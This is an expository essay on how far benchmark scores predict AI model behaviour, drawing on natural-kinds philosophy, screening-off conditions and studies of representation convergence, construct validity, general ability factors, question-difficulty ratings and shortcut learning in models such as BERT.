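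Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, goes further and equates how natural a kind is with how projectible it is. On this view, water and "things discovered on a Tuesday" are near opposite ends of one scale, and no line divides natural kinds from the rest. "Fish" once covered all aquatic animals, including whales and starfish. That class supported some predictions, such as that its members need water to survive, but the modern class of cold-blooded vertebrates with gills supports more interesting ones.

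Valero distinguishes two dimensions of projectibility: how many generalizations a kind supports and how many exceptions those generalizations have. Electrons have few properties to predict, but the predictions never fail. Among capability labels, "adds numbers of up to four digits" might support a few very reliable predictions, while "good at mathematics" might support many unreliable ones.

### Selection and shallow similarity

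David Papineau reached a similar view by asking why a mental state has the same effects in everyone even though its mechanisms differ from person to person, a question Fodor could not answer. He compares this to a diet of reheated sprouts that gives everyone sore knees, through a virus in one person, gout in another and a nutritional deficiency in a third. Nobody would accept that as a coincidence. Water heaters with very different thermostats also all switch off when the water is hot enough, but this is unsurprising because people designed them to. Papineau thinks natural selection and learning explain the common effects of mental states in the same way. Where nothing has selected for an effect, as in chemistry, he expects any regularity to come from a shared physical mechanism.

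Block considers the objection to his own view that such explanations are too easy to invent. Distracting pain seems useful because it makes a creature attend to its injury, but someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better to ignore the ankle. Both explanations are plausible, and they lead to opposite predictions about whether pain will distract the next creature. Many traits may also be by-products of others. Block answers that by-products can project too, because if there are only a few ways to make an eye, their side effects will recur whether or not they were ever useful. He acknowledges that nobody knows how strict the limits on possible designs are.

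*The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It* (Godman 2015) objects that selection supports only shallow similarities. If the class of pains includes whatever has been selected to make creatures avoid injury, we can predict that the next pain will lead to avoidance, but little else. Godman contrasts this with John Stuart Mill's example of horses, which share many properties beyond those we use to recognize them. White horses share nothing more, except what follows from being white. Papineau concedes that typical natural kinds support many laws and that kinds based on selection may support only one, but he does not seem to find this decisive.

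Godman thinks shared ancestry is a better basis for prediction. Moth and eagle wings evolved separately and share little beyond their function, whereas one moth's wing is a good guide to another's. She adds that culture can pass on the same content through very different physical forms, such as texts, gestures and skills. Her argument is compatible with Block's natural limits, but it means that anyone who relies on those limits has to show that they are strict enough.

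### What training rewards

Training a neural network resembles selection because it rewards right answers whatever mechanism produces them. Block's distinction therefore suggests that abilities the training objective rewards should appear in many different models, while by-products of one architecture or data set should not.

For the two adders, accuracy on short sums is a design property. Accuracy on eight-digit sums is a by-product if the training examples included no sums that long, and we can project it only if few mechanisms could have earned the reward. There are almost 100 million ordered pairs of numbers with two to four digits, so a network with a million weights could not store a separate answer for each. This storage limit rules out pure memorization but not a patchwork of heuristics. To predict accuracy on long sums from the Disney Principle, an evaluator would need a limit that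 also ruled out the patchwork.

Suppose one developer's models split long numbers into three-digit chunks and make most of their errors where two chunks meet. These errors are an accidental by-product of the splitting, but they should still project to other models that split numbers in the same way. Models with different architectures might also share a by-product if they learned from the same text. If many web pages repeat a wrong date for a battle, many models may repeat it too, although no developer meant to reward the mistake. When several models have a common source, finding the same quirk in all of them is therefore weak evidence that the quirk is a design property.

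### Do trained networks converge?

At each layer, a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called its representation of the input. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learned from images and another from text. If so, much of what is inside a capable model would be a design property. Researchers have since disagreed about what converges.

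Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching texts. One of their measures counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Another, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among all the items. They found that raw scores can rise for reasons unrelated to convergence. Wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and texts and counted only similarity above the shuffled level.

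After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree about which items are near each other, but not about how far apart the items are. A correlation of 0.85 means that more capable models tend to agree more, but they may still not agree closely. The language models were also early ones, from the BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families.

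In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reported in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. For each model, they joined all the items into a single tree with the shortest total length. More capable models tended to have trees that shared more links, but this trend flattened when they gave full credit only to links of matching length. A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so comparing the trees mostly repeated the neighbour test.

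Shi and colleagues also argue that the shuffling correction can remove a trend, because it subtracts the best match score across all layers, which can rise with model size. For the first LLaMA models, the correction changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, corrected CKA kept the direction of its trend with model size, so they consider overall convergence an open question. They make a similar point about *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger collections of items and inferred that models share only coarse structure. In a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the test requires finer agreement.

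These disputes help explain why general verdicts on convergence differ so much. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence "already overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what models converge to, while *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation. Shi and colleagues point out that two models can pass one test of agreement and fail a stricter one, which is another example of Block's relativity. Suppose a firm replaces the model behind its document search. If the old and new models agree about which documents are nearest neighbours, the ten most similar documents will be mostly the same as before. But a rule that flags every document within a certain distance might need a new threshold.

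Similar representations also don't guarantee that models use them in the same way. Usama and Chang (*Convergence Without Understanding*, 2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Raw CKA can be inflated, so the size of the drop is more informative than the 0.875 figure. Part of the drop might come from the models' different vocabularies, since the last layers prepare the output.

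Some of the similarity did not come from training. In a separate comparison, untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones. The models also differed in how much they depended on a single component. Usama and Chang switched off attention heads one at a time, and the most influential head they tried changed 63% of the answers in a small Qwen model but 20% in a Llama model. The degree of dependence on one head looks like a realization property, and a researcher who had studied only the Qwen model would have badly overestimated the effect in the Llama model.

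### Telling them apart beforehand

An evaluator can first ask whether the property helps with what training rewards. Trott suggests looking for mechanisms closely tied to the pieces of text a model processes and to the task of predicting the next piece. His example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and predicts that the same piece will follow it again. This is an obvious way to predict repeated text, and researchers have found such heads in models of many sizes. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so it should not carry over to other models.

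She can then ask how many other mechanisms would earn the same reward. Usama and Chang found that models resembled one another more on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved (CKA of 0.897 versus 0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so models that succeed have to work alike, whereas there are many good ways to reason about science or everyday events. This explanation applies the Disney Principle to algorithms, but they proposed it after seeing the results and say it needs independent testing.

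Researchers can correct a wrong guess about where a property comes from by comparing networks. If untrained networks already have the property, it comes from the architecture and should appear in other models with that architecture. If it changes when only the random seed changes, it may not project even to the developer's next training run. If it persists when researchers change the seed, the architecture and the data but keep the objective, it is more likely to be a design property.

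Knowing the training objective may not be enough to predict what networks will have in common. Shi and colleagues worked out mathematically what similarities to expect among networks of each of two simple kinds. In the first kind, which learns to compress and reconstruct its input, the training procedure determines whether separate runs produce the same distances. In the second, which learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, two different objectives produce the same ranking of distances but not the same distances. Tests specified in advance confirmed the main predictions for these simple networks, but results from trained networks that didn't meet the mathematical assumptions contradicted several of the predictions.

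Because explanations based on a model's design are easy to invent afterwards, an evaluator should write down her predictions before she tests a new family of models. She might predict that another developer's one-digit-at-a-time models will be as accurate on short sums as the models that split numbers into three-digit chunks, but won't make the same errors at the boundaries between chunks. If they do make those errors, the chunks were not the cause, or at least not the only one.

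## When a score makes the mechanism irrelevant to a prediction

Some predictions about a model don't depend on whether it splits numbers into chunks or reads them one digit at a time. If two models that differ in this way are equally accurate on short sums, an evaluator can predict how many of the next thousand short sums each will get right without knowing which method it uses.

Let S be a model's score, M its mechanism and Y the outcome she wants to predict. She can ignore the mechanism if

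P(Y | S, M) = P(Y | S)

A score screens off the mechanism from an outcome if the probability of the outcome given both the score and the mechanism equals its probability given the score alone, for every mechanism that models with that score use. The forecast is then the same whichever of these mechanisms a model uses, even if they have as little in common as jadeite and nephrite.

### Short sums and long sums

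Suppose both constructed adders got 90% of the three-digit sums on the test right. Each then has a 90% chance of getting a new three-digit sum right. Learning which one works by carrying digits doesn't change that chance, so the score screens off the mechanism for this prediction.

A high score doesn't make the mechanism irrelevant to predictions about eight-digit sums. In the population where nine in ten high scorers carry, the evaluator should raise her forecast from 78.5% to 85% if she learns that the model carries, and lower it to 20% if she learns that it uses a patchwork.

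Even for short sums, the mechanism is completely irrelevant only if the score is precise. Suppose that carrying models have averaged 95% on short sums and patchwork models 80%, and that the evaluator weights this history as heavily as 100 test questions. A new model gets 90 of 100 questions right. Her forecast for its next short sum should be 92.5% if the model carries, halfway between 95% and 90%, but only 85% if it uses a patchwork. If the model instead got 9,000 of 10,000 questions right, both forecasts would be almost exactly 90%. A longer test can make the mechanism irrelevant to predictions about new short sums, but not about long ones.

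### Conditional irrelevance

In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) describes a causal version of this condition, which he calls conditional irrelevance. He wants to explain how a science such as economics can succeed without describing atoms. One of his examples is a pigeon that pecks at anything red. Changing a target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking, but changing it from scarlet to crimson would make no difference, because the target would still be red. A detailed variable, such as the target's exact colour, is conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing it can alter the effect, but only by altering some broader variable, such as whether the target is red.

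Woodward defines the condition by what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose a firm replaces the carrying model in its invoice assistant with a patchwork model that is equally accurate on short sums. If the assistant gets as many totals right as before, the mechanism is conditionally irrelevant to how many totals are right. The broader variable here is the model's accuracy on short sums. It can't be the score, because a score records past answers and doesn't cause later ones.

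Woodward points out that conditional irrelevance is much stronger than multiple realization, which requires only that some different mechanisms give rise to the same broader property. Conditional irrelevance requires that none of the differences among those mechanisms matter to the effect. Woodward also allows weaker versions, which have rare exceptions or hold only in the most likely circumstances. For example, an evaluator might find that the mechanism is irrelevant among the models now on sale, though a new architecture could be an exception.

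He doesn't assume that psychology meets the condition. He thinks facts about neurons probably affect many psychological outcomes even when the psychological facts stay the same, so an explanation using both would be better than one using psychology alone. In *Autonomy generalised*, Robertson (2021) develops this into an account on which a science can be partly autonomous, because some lower-level details matter to its predictions and others don't.

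A stronger objection is that functional states never meet the condition. Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, imagines replacing the realizer of pain in a human with the corresponding state of a cyborg. If the realizer were irrelevant, the person would still avoid whatever hurt them, but a seizure or no reaction seems far more likely. Rellihan thinks this supports Kim's view that pain is not a genuine kind.

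The objection has less force against capability labels. Both adders take in text and put out text, so a firm can replace one whole model with another without changing the rest of its software. The objection does apply to the adders' parts, because a carrying step moved from one network into another would probably stop working.

### Two repairs

When the score doesn't screen off the mechanism, the evaluator can either enrich the score or find out the mechanism. To enrich it, she could test the adders on longer sums and report accuracy separately for each length:

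| Digits | Carrying model | Patchwork model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 97% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 87% | 83% |
| 5 | 84% | 50% |
| 6 | 81% | 20% |

The carrying model's figures follow from its accuracy of 96.5% per column, and the patchwork model's are invented. Both models still average 90% on the original test of two to four digits, but from the fuller profile the evaluator would forecast about 75% at eight digits for the carrying model and close to zero for the patchwork model. Learning how the models work would then change her forecasts very little.

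The profile could still mislead her. A model that carried correctly but could handle only six columns would have the same profile as the carrying model, and would fail at eight digits. She could rule this out by testing eight-digit sums directly, but then she would no longer be predicting performance on an untested task.

Someone using a score to make predictions can sometimes get more information from the same questions, because an average doesn't show which answers were right. Reynolds gives an example from a 2026 data set in which researchers added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, a model's average score typically changed by less than one percentage point, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. Its scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average.

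Psychologists who design tests have formal methods for using such patterns. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe one that represents a test-taker as a list of skills, each either mastered or not. The designers specify which skills each question needs. They also allow for a chance that a test-taker slips despite having the skills, or answers correctly without them, by luck or by a shortcut. One version requires every listed skill to solve a question, while another requires only one of them, which suits a task that models can do by several methods. These methods assume that, once we know a test-taker's skills, the remaining errors are random. Jo and Wilson argue that AI models often violate this assumption, because their answers shift systematically with the wording of a question or the settings of the model.

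The other repair is to condition on the mechanism. If the evaluator knows that a model carries, she knows to use the column law. She can then use the model's score to supply the number the formula needs and forecast its accuracy at any length, including about 49% at twenty digits.

These repairs affect the capability label differently. A profile describes only what a model does, so all models with the same profile get the same label, even if one works in a way nobody has seen before. The label becomes more specific but remains functional. Conditioning on the mechanism splits "can add" into "adds by carrying" and "adds by patchwork", much as Kim's local theories split pain by species. Two models could then get different labels even if they had answered every question so far identically.

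### When to split a kind

Scientists have often split a kind after discovering that it has more than one mechanism. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver 2004) examines an unstated rule that neuroscientists tend to follow: if a supposed instance of a kind has two distinct realizers, there are really two kinds. The standard example is memory. After surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain, a patient known as H.M. could no longer retain new facts or events, but he could still learn new skills. Researchers concluded that the two sorts of memory have separate mechanisms and are different kinds.

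Craver accepts this conclusion but thinks the rule has limits. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran used similar reasoning to argue that the self is an illusion. Some people with brain damage can't consciously recognise objects but can still reach for them accurately, and he inferred that no single thing in the brain does both. Craver replies that mice and frogs also contain many independent mechanisms, yet nobody has abandoned the category "mouse" for that reason. He suggests applying the rule to activities, such as remembering, and not to whole entities, such as a mouse or a self.

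Craver thinks we should split a kind, even a kind of activity, only if it has separate mechanisms and we can also distinguish the results by their circumstances and history, as we can with memory for facts and memory for skills. A person's two kidneys can fail independently, but they filter blood in the same way, so we don't say there are two kinds of filtering.

Suppose a model recalls common sums and works out the rest by carrying digits, and engineers can disable the recall without affecting the carrying. The two processes respond to different sums and probably developed from different training examples, so an evaluator has good reason to score them separately. But she should be careful about inferring two mechanisms from such damage alone. Craver cites David Plaut's argument that damage can disrupt two abilities independently even when they share one neural network.

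Craver's rule covers two mechanisms in one individual, so it doesn't apply to carrying in one model and a patchwork in another. A broader rule would split any cluster of properties that more than one mechanism explains, and merge any two kinds that the same mechanism explains. Craver criticised this approach in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), arguing that convention unavoidably helps decide which mechanisms define a kind, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. According to *In Response to Craver* (2016), his objection is that people may lump or split the same kind differently depending on which mechanism they consult.

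Once an evaluator chooses what to predict, she has much less freedom in how to classify models, because how well a classification predicts it depends on the models themselves. To predict accuracy on eight-digit sums, she can group a model that looks up each column in a table with one that counts. To predict the effects of compression, she may have to separate them, because compression might damage one more than the other.

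### Drop, split or keep: the dispute over "concept"

Psychologists and philosophers have had a similar dispute about the word "concept". A person's knowledge of dogs may include a summary of their typical features, memories of particular dogs, and beliefs about why dogs behave as they do. Psychologists call these a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory. Edouard Machery argues that these three have too little in common to form a scientific kind, and that psychologists should drop the term "concept" and study each under its own name.

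Piccinini and Scott, in *Splitting Concepts*, also think concepts may divide into several kinds. One possible reason is that psychologists need different representations, which the mind processes independently, to explain different sets of phenomena. Another is that they need different representations to explain how people respond to different kinds of category. Weiskopf would keep the general term because he counts concepts as a functional kind, whose members do a common job in thinking despite their different structures. Taylor, in *Emotions, Concepts and the Indeterminacy of Natural Kinds*, argues that this debate has reached an impasse because what counts as a natural kind is partly indeterminate.

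An evaluator has the same options for "legal reasoning". She could drop the label and report only results on named tasks, split it into narrower labels, or keep it as a name for whatever earns a high score. She can choose different options for different purposes. If the score screens off the mechanism for most of the predictions lawyers make with the label, she has good reason to keep it. She can use narrower labels for the other predictions, even if the broad one is still convenient in conversation.

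### Defining a capability by its relations

Anyone who keeps a broad label such as "reasoning" has to say what it means. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) proposes defining it by a nomological network, an idea the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. The network specifies how a capability should relate to particular tasks and to other capabilities, and researchers then test whether the scores fit those relations. On this view, "reasoning" is defined by its place in the network rather than by any single benchmark.

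Freiesleben's procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers specify the network. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning includes tasks such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism. It should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.
2. They build a benchmark for each task. The questions should represent the task and be absent from the models' training data, and independently built benchmarks for the same task should give similar results.
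3. They combine the task scores into a weighted average and check whether its correlations with other capabilities match the network.
4. If the correlations don't match, they revise either the benchmarks or the network.

The last step can be difficult, because a mismatch doesn't show whether the benchmarks or the network is wrong. For example, some studies suggest that a language model can score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory. The tests may be poor, or reasoning may depend less on working memory in language models than it does in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since methods for validating them are still immature. Revising the network would also change what "reasoning" means.

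He acknowledges that a theory of human abilities may not fit language models. He starts from one anyway because people who hear that a model can "reason" will take the word to mean what it means for a person, and the technical definition should match what they expect. This is a good reason to choose a definition, but it doesn't show that their expectations are correct.

A network also makes the score more informative, because it replaces one result with a pattern of results across tasks. But the correlations between tasks may not hold for new models. If nearly all tested models add by carrying digits, the network for "addition" might pass its tests, and a new patchwork model could still score 90% on short sums and fail the other tasks. Freiesleben doesn't say how many of the other tests a new model must take before researchers can use its score on one test in place of the rest.

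A network can also fit the data without supporting the prediction someone wants to make. Reynolds describes a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models psychological tests of sexism, racism and moral attitudes. The scores correlated with one another as theories about people predict. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, for example. But the models ranked differently by score than by behaviour in matched practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Freiesleben requires a separate check when people use a score to predict something practical, such as how well a model will fill in tax forms. That check would have caught this failure, but evaluators have to repeat it for each new use.

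### Auditing each step from score to use

Reynolds concentrates on those uses. His non-composition principle is that two inferences can each be justified even when the longer inference that joins them is not. In his example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the relevant texts come with the question. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos that a product drafts after searching a database. These findings don't establish that the reviewed memos will be sound. Suppose the product fails to find an important case for one memo in five, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't include looking for missing cases. A fifth of the final memos would then be defective, even though both findings would still be true.

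Some vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations on the grounds that they drew on authoritative databases. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for each company.

Reynolds's audit is meant to catch such gaps. For each step, the evaluator records the system, cases, conditions, outcome and period, and checks whether the result of one study is the starting point of the next. In the memo example it isn't, because neither study measured missing cases.

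The longer inference can fail even if all the records match. Let B be a system's benchmark result, D the state of its draft (defective or sound) and Z the state of the final memo after review. Within the target population T,

P<sub>T</sub>(Z | B) = Σ<sub>d</sub> P<sub>T</sub>(Z | D = d, B) × P<sub>T</sub>(D = d | B)

To predict final defects from a benchmark result, an evaluator multiplies the probability of each possible draft state given that result by the probability that the final memo is defective given both the draft state and the result, then adds up the products. She may have one study of how benchmark results relate to drafts and another of how drafts relate to final memos. But the second study usually estimates P(Z | D), while the calculation requires P(Z | D, B). She can use P(Z | D) if the benchmark result adds no information about the final memo once she knows the state of the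 draft. This is another screening-off condition, with the draft in place of the score and the benchmark result in place of the mechanism.

Reynolds imagines reviewers who catch 90% of defective drafts overall. Systems with high benchmark scores mostly leave out cases, which reviewers find hard to notice, while low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which reviewers easily catch. The hypothetical figures below show how much this difference could matter. They assume that each system drafts 1,000 memos and that review never introduces a new defect.

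| System | Defective drafts | Final defects if reviewers catch 90% | Actual final defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 50 (40 omissions, 10 inventions) | 5 | 20 |
| Low benchmark score | 200 (10 omissions, 190 inventions) | 20 | 5 |

In this example, the reviewers catch every invented citation but only half of the omissions. They catch 225 of the 250 defective drafts, so the 90% figure is correct, but it gives the wrong prediction for both systems and makes the worse one look better. The evaluator can fix the inference by recording the type of defect. Reviewers catch each type equally often whichever system produced it, so once she knows the type, the benchmark score is irrelevant. Like the profile by number of digits, this fix adds a distinction that the original measure averaged over.

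Reynolds also points out that a firm may not need the longer inference, because it can sample its own reviewed memos and count the defects. A low count would support using that product for those memos, even if nobody knew whether the underlying model was good at legal reasoning. It would not show that the benchmark had predicted the result.

The audit doesn't specify which differences evaluators should look for. Someone who had never thought of missing cases would record "defect" for both systems and find that everything matched. Reynolds acknowledges that the list of possible problems has to come from experience and knowledge of the field, and that an evaluator could rescue a failed claim by narrowing it until it passed. He also says researchers still need to test whether the audit improves people's decisions. Differences in mechanism are easy to miss in the same way. An audit record would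 identify each adder by name and version, but it wouldn't show that only one of them carries unless someone had thought to ask how the models handle long sums.

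## Predicting performance on untested tasks

Evaluators can't think of every task worth testing a model on. This would matter less if models that do well on the tested tasks nearly always did well on others too. Researchers have looked for this pattern in the results of thousands of models.

### The general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and attributed this to a single general ability. In psychology, a general factor is a quantity that accounts for much of the correlation among many tests. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and called it "Artificial General Ability".

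Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar pattern among 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles on which earlier language models had done no better than the average person. The correlation between two tasks averaged 0.64, where 1 means that the models rank identically on both tasks and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. But how well a model's rank on one task predicted its rank on another varied widely between pairs of tasks. The correlation was 0.93 for two tasks that involved recalling the attributes of listed objects, but only 0.11 for a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars.

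*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, applies principal component analysis to a more varied set of benchmarks, including science questions, software repair and video games. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first sum captured about half the variation and gave similar positive weights to most benchmarks, so Epoch AI calls it "general capability".

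The second component was high for models that did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Predictions based only on general capability would therefore have tended to overestimate Claude at advanced mathematics and underestimate it at agentic work. However, this component was only borderline distinguishable from chance. Epoch AI also filled in many models' missing benchmark scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more uniform than they were.

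### Leaving a task out

To test whether a general factor predicts more than the scores it summarises, researchers have to leave some tasks out. Kearns did this with each of the 19 puzzle tasks in turn and compared three ways of predicting the missing scores. One used only a model's size, measured in parameters. Another used the principal components of the scores on the other 18 tasks. The third was Kearns's own structured capabilities model, which assumes that size influences a few underlying capabilities and that these influence the scores. It also models error specific to each task, such as the effect of an oddly worded instruction, which principal component analysis would include in a capability.

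The average squared error was 3.56 with size alone, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with the structured model. Kearns measured errors on a transformed scale, so they aren't percentage points. Scores on other tasks clearly predicted performance better than size did. The evidence that the structured model predicts better than principal components is weaker. It did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and most of it came from a single task about sequences of events. Without that task, the average would have been 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components.

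The procedure also needed results on the task it was predicting. Kearns used the lowest-scoring 80% of models on the omitted task to learn how that task depended on the capabilities, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. This tests whether weaker models' results on a task help predict stronger models' results. An evaluator could not use the procedure for a task that no model has tried, because there would be no scores to learn from.

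### Rating the questions

A method called ADeLe avoids this problem by rating how demanding a new question is before any model has answered it. Difficulty matters because models with the same average score, like the two adders, may fail on different questions. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that an average score therefore can't predict results on a test with a different mix of easy and hard questions.

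*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, which measures the difficulty of questions on 18 scales instead of one. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, fields of knowledge such as natural science, and features of the question such as how unusual it is. The language model GPT-4o rates each question on each scale, following written instructions, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

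The researchers rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on several scales and gave the questions to 15 models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Low ability on one scale can explain a failure even if the model is strong on the others. To predict performance, they trained a separate statistical predictor for each model on the question ratings and that model's record of right and wrong answers.

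To measure how well a predictor worked, the researchers paired questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, then calculated how often the predictor had given the correctly answered question the higher chance of success. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictor based on demand ratings averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A language model trained to predict success from the wording of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on left-out tasks, and it did much worse on left-out benchmarks. The demand ratings thus seem to capture something that carries over to new material better than wording does.

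A result of 0.75 means the predictor still ranked one pair in four in the wrong order. Its probabilities were more accurate on average, differing from actual success rates by about four percentage points on omitted benchmarks. It could therefore help a firm estimate how many of a thousand new questions a model will get right, even if it often misjudges individual questions. The decline on omitted benchmarks was larger for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their tests contained too few very hard questions to show where the best models fail.

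ADeLe is a more elaborate version of reporting accuracy separately for each number of digits. It fits a separate predictor to each model, so it doesn't assume that different models use the same mechanism, only that each model will respond to the rated demands on new tasks as it did on old ones. The patchwork adder could violate this assumption. An eight-digit sum requires no deeper reasoning than a three-digit one, so the two might get similar ratings for quantitative reasoning. The predictor could then predict the model's failure only from the scales for unusual or lengthy questions.

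The ratings also show why broad capability labels can mislead. One benchmark of civil service examination questions is meant to measure logical reasoning but makes considerable demands on several other abilities, so a low score could have many causes. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the study, which *Nature* published in April 2026, also attributes researchers' disagreement about whether AI models can reason to their use of tests that demanded very different levels of the same abilities. A claim that a model can reason therefore needs to specify a level, just as a claim that it can add needs to specify a number of digits.

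### One hundred copies of BERT

An older experiment shows that a score can be a poor guide to performance on a new task, even for almost identical models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same version of BERT and learned from the same examples, but differed in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final component that chose the answer. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

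The researchers then used a harder test designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for matching words will wrongly predict that it does. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

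*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies that did relatively well on such sentences used syntax, while the others used something like word matching. It also cites evidence that the two groups ended up in separate regions of weight space, with worse-performing weights between them. The two groups are thus real counterparts to the carrying and patchwork adders. Their standard scores don't screen off the mechanism, because even when a copy's score is known, learning that it uses syntax should raise the forecast for its performance on swapped sentences.

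Comparing the copies' answers to individual questions on the standard test would have helped very little, because any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. To discover the difference, evaluators needed questions on which the two strategies give different answers.

The difference in strategy hardly affected scores on other kinds of sentence. Every copy scored at least 93% on each of the three groups of questions for which a shortcut gave the right answer. None scored above 4% on passives, where they would wrongly infer "the student stopped the doctor" from "the student was stopped by the doctor". Someone who had tested only one copy could have predicted the others' scores on passives to within 4 points, but might have been more than 60 points wrong about swapped sentences.

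### Right answers from unintended rules

More recent models have also reached right answers in ways the test's designers didn't intend. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes an experiment with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside" and "horizontal". Each puzzle shows how a few coloured grids change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Mitchell's group asked people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well as produce the grid.

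When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' other rules either didn't fit the examples or fitted them without using the intended concept. The models received each grid as an array of numbers that stood for colours (8 was light blue, for instance), and some of their rules relied on the numerical values. Such a rule might stop working if someone numbered the colours differently, although the puzzle would look the same to a person.

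Suppose a person and a model both solve 80 of 100 puzzles, and the new numbering makes every unintended rule fail. The person's score would fall to 72 and the model's to 56. The real difference would probably be smaller, because some unintended rules don't depend on the numbers, but no one could predict it from the original scores alone.

A model's stated rule is indirect evidence of how it solved a puzzle. Mitchell thinks the rules are informative here because they almost always matched the grids the models produced, even when both were wrong. The Qwen3 model that wrote incorrect steps alongside correct sums is a reason for caution, because a model's account of its method can differ from the process that produced its answer.

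Scores can also lead evaluators to expect too little. The models did much worse when they received the puzzles as images, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged the grid's dimensions. An evaluator with only those scores might wrongly predict that the models would fail on the same puzzles presented as text.

### When the rankings disagree

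In the BERT experiment, standard scores failed to distinguish between models. Scores can also rank models wrongly, as they did in a study of psychological questionnaires that Reynolds cites. In that study, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaires to 17 models and paired each questionnaire with a practical task.

To test for sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black people moving to an American city, and the researchers measured whether the models steered white users toward better-off areas. For moral values, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas. On every measure, the rankings from the questionnaire and the task had a weak positive correlation or a negative one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low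 for sexism on the questionnaire but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity, which can hurt a candidate's chances of being hired.

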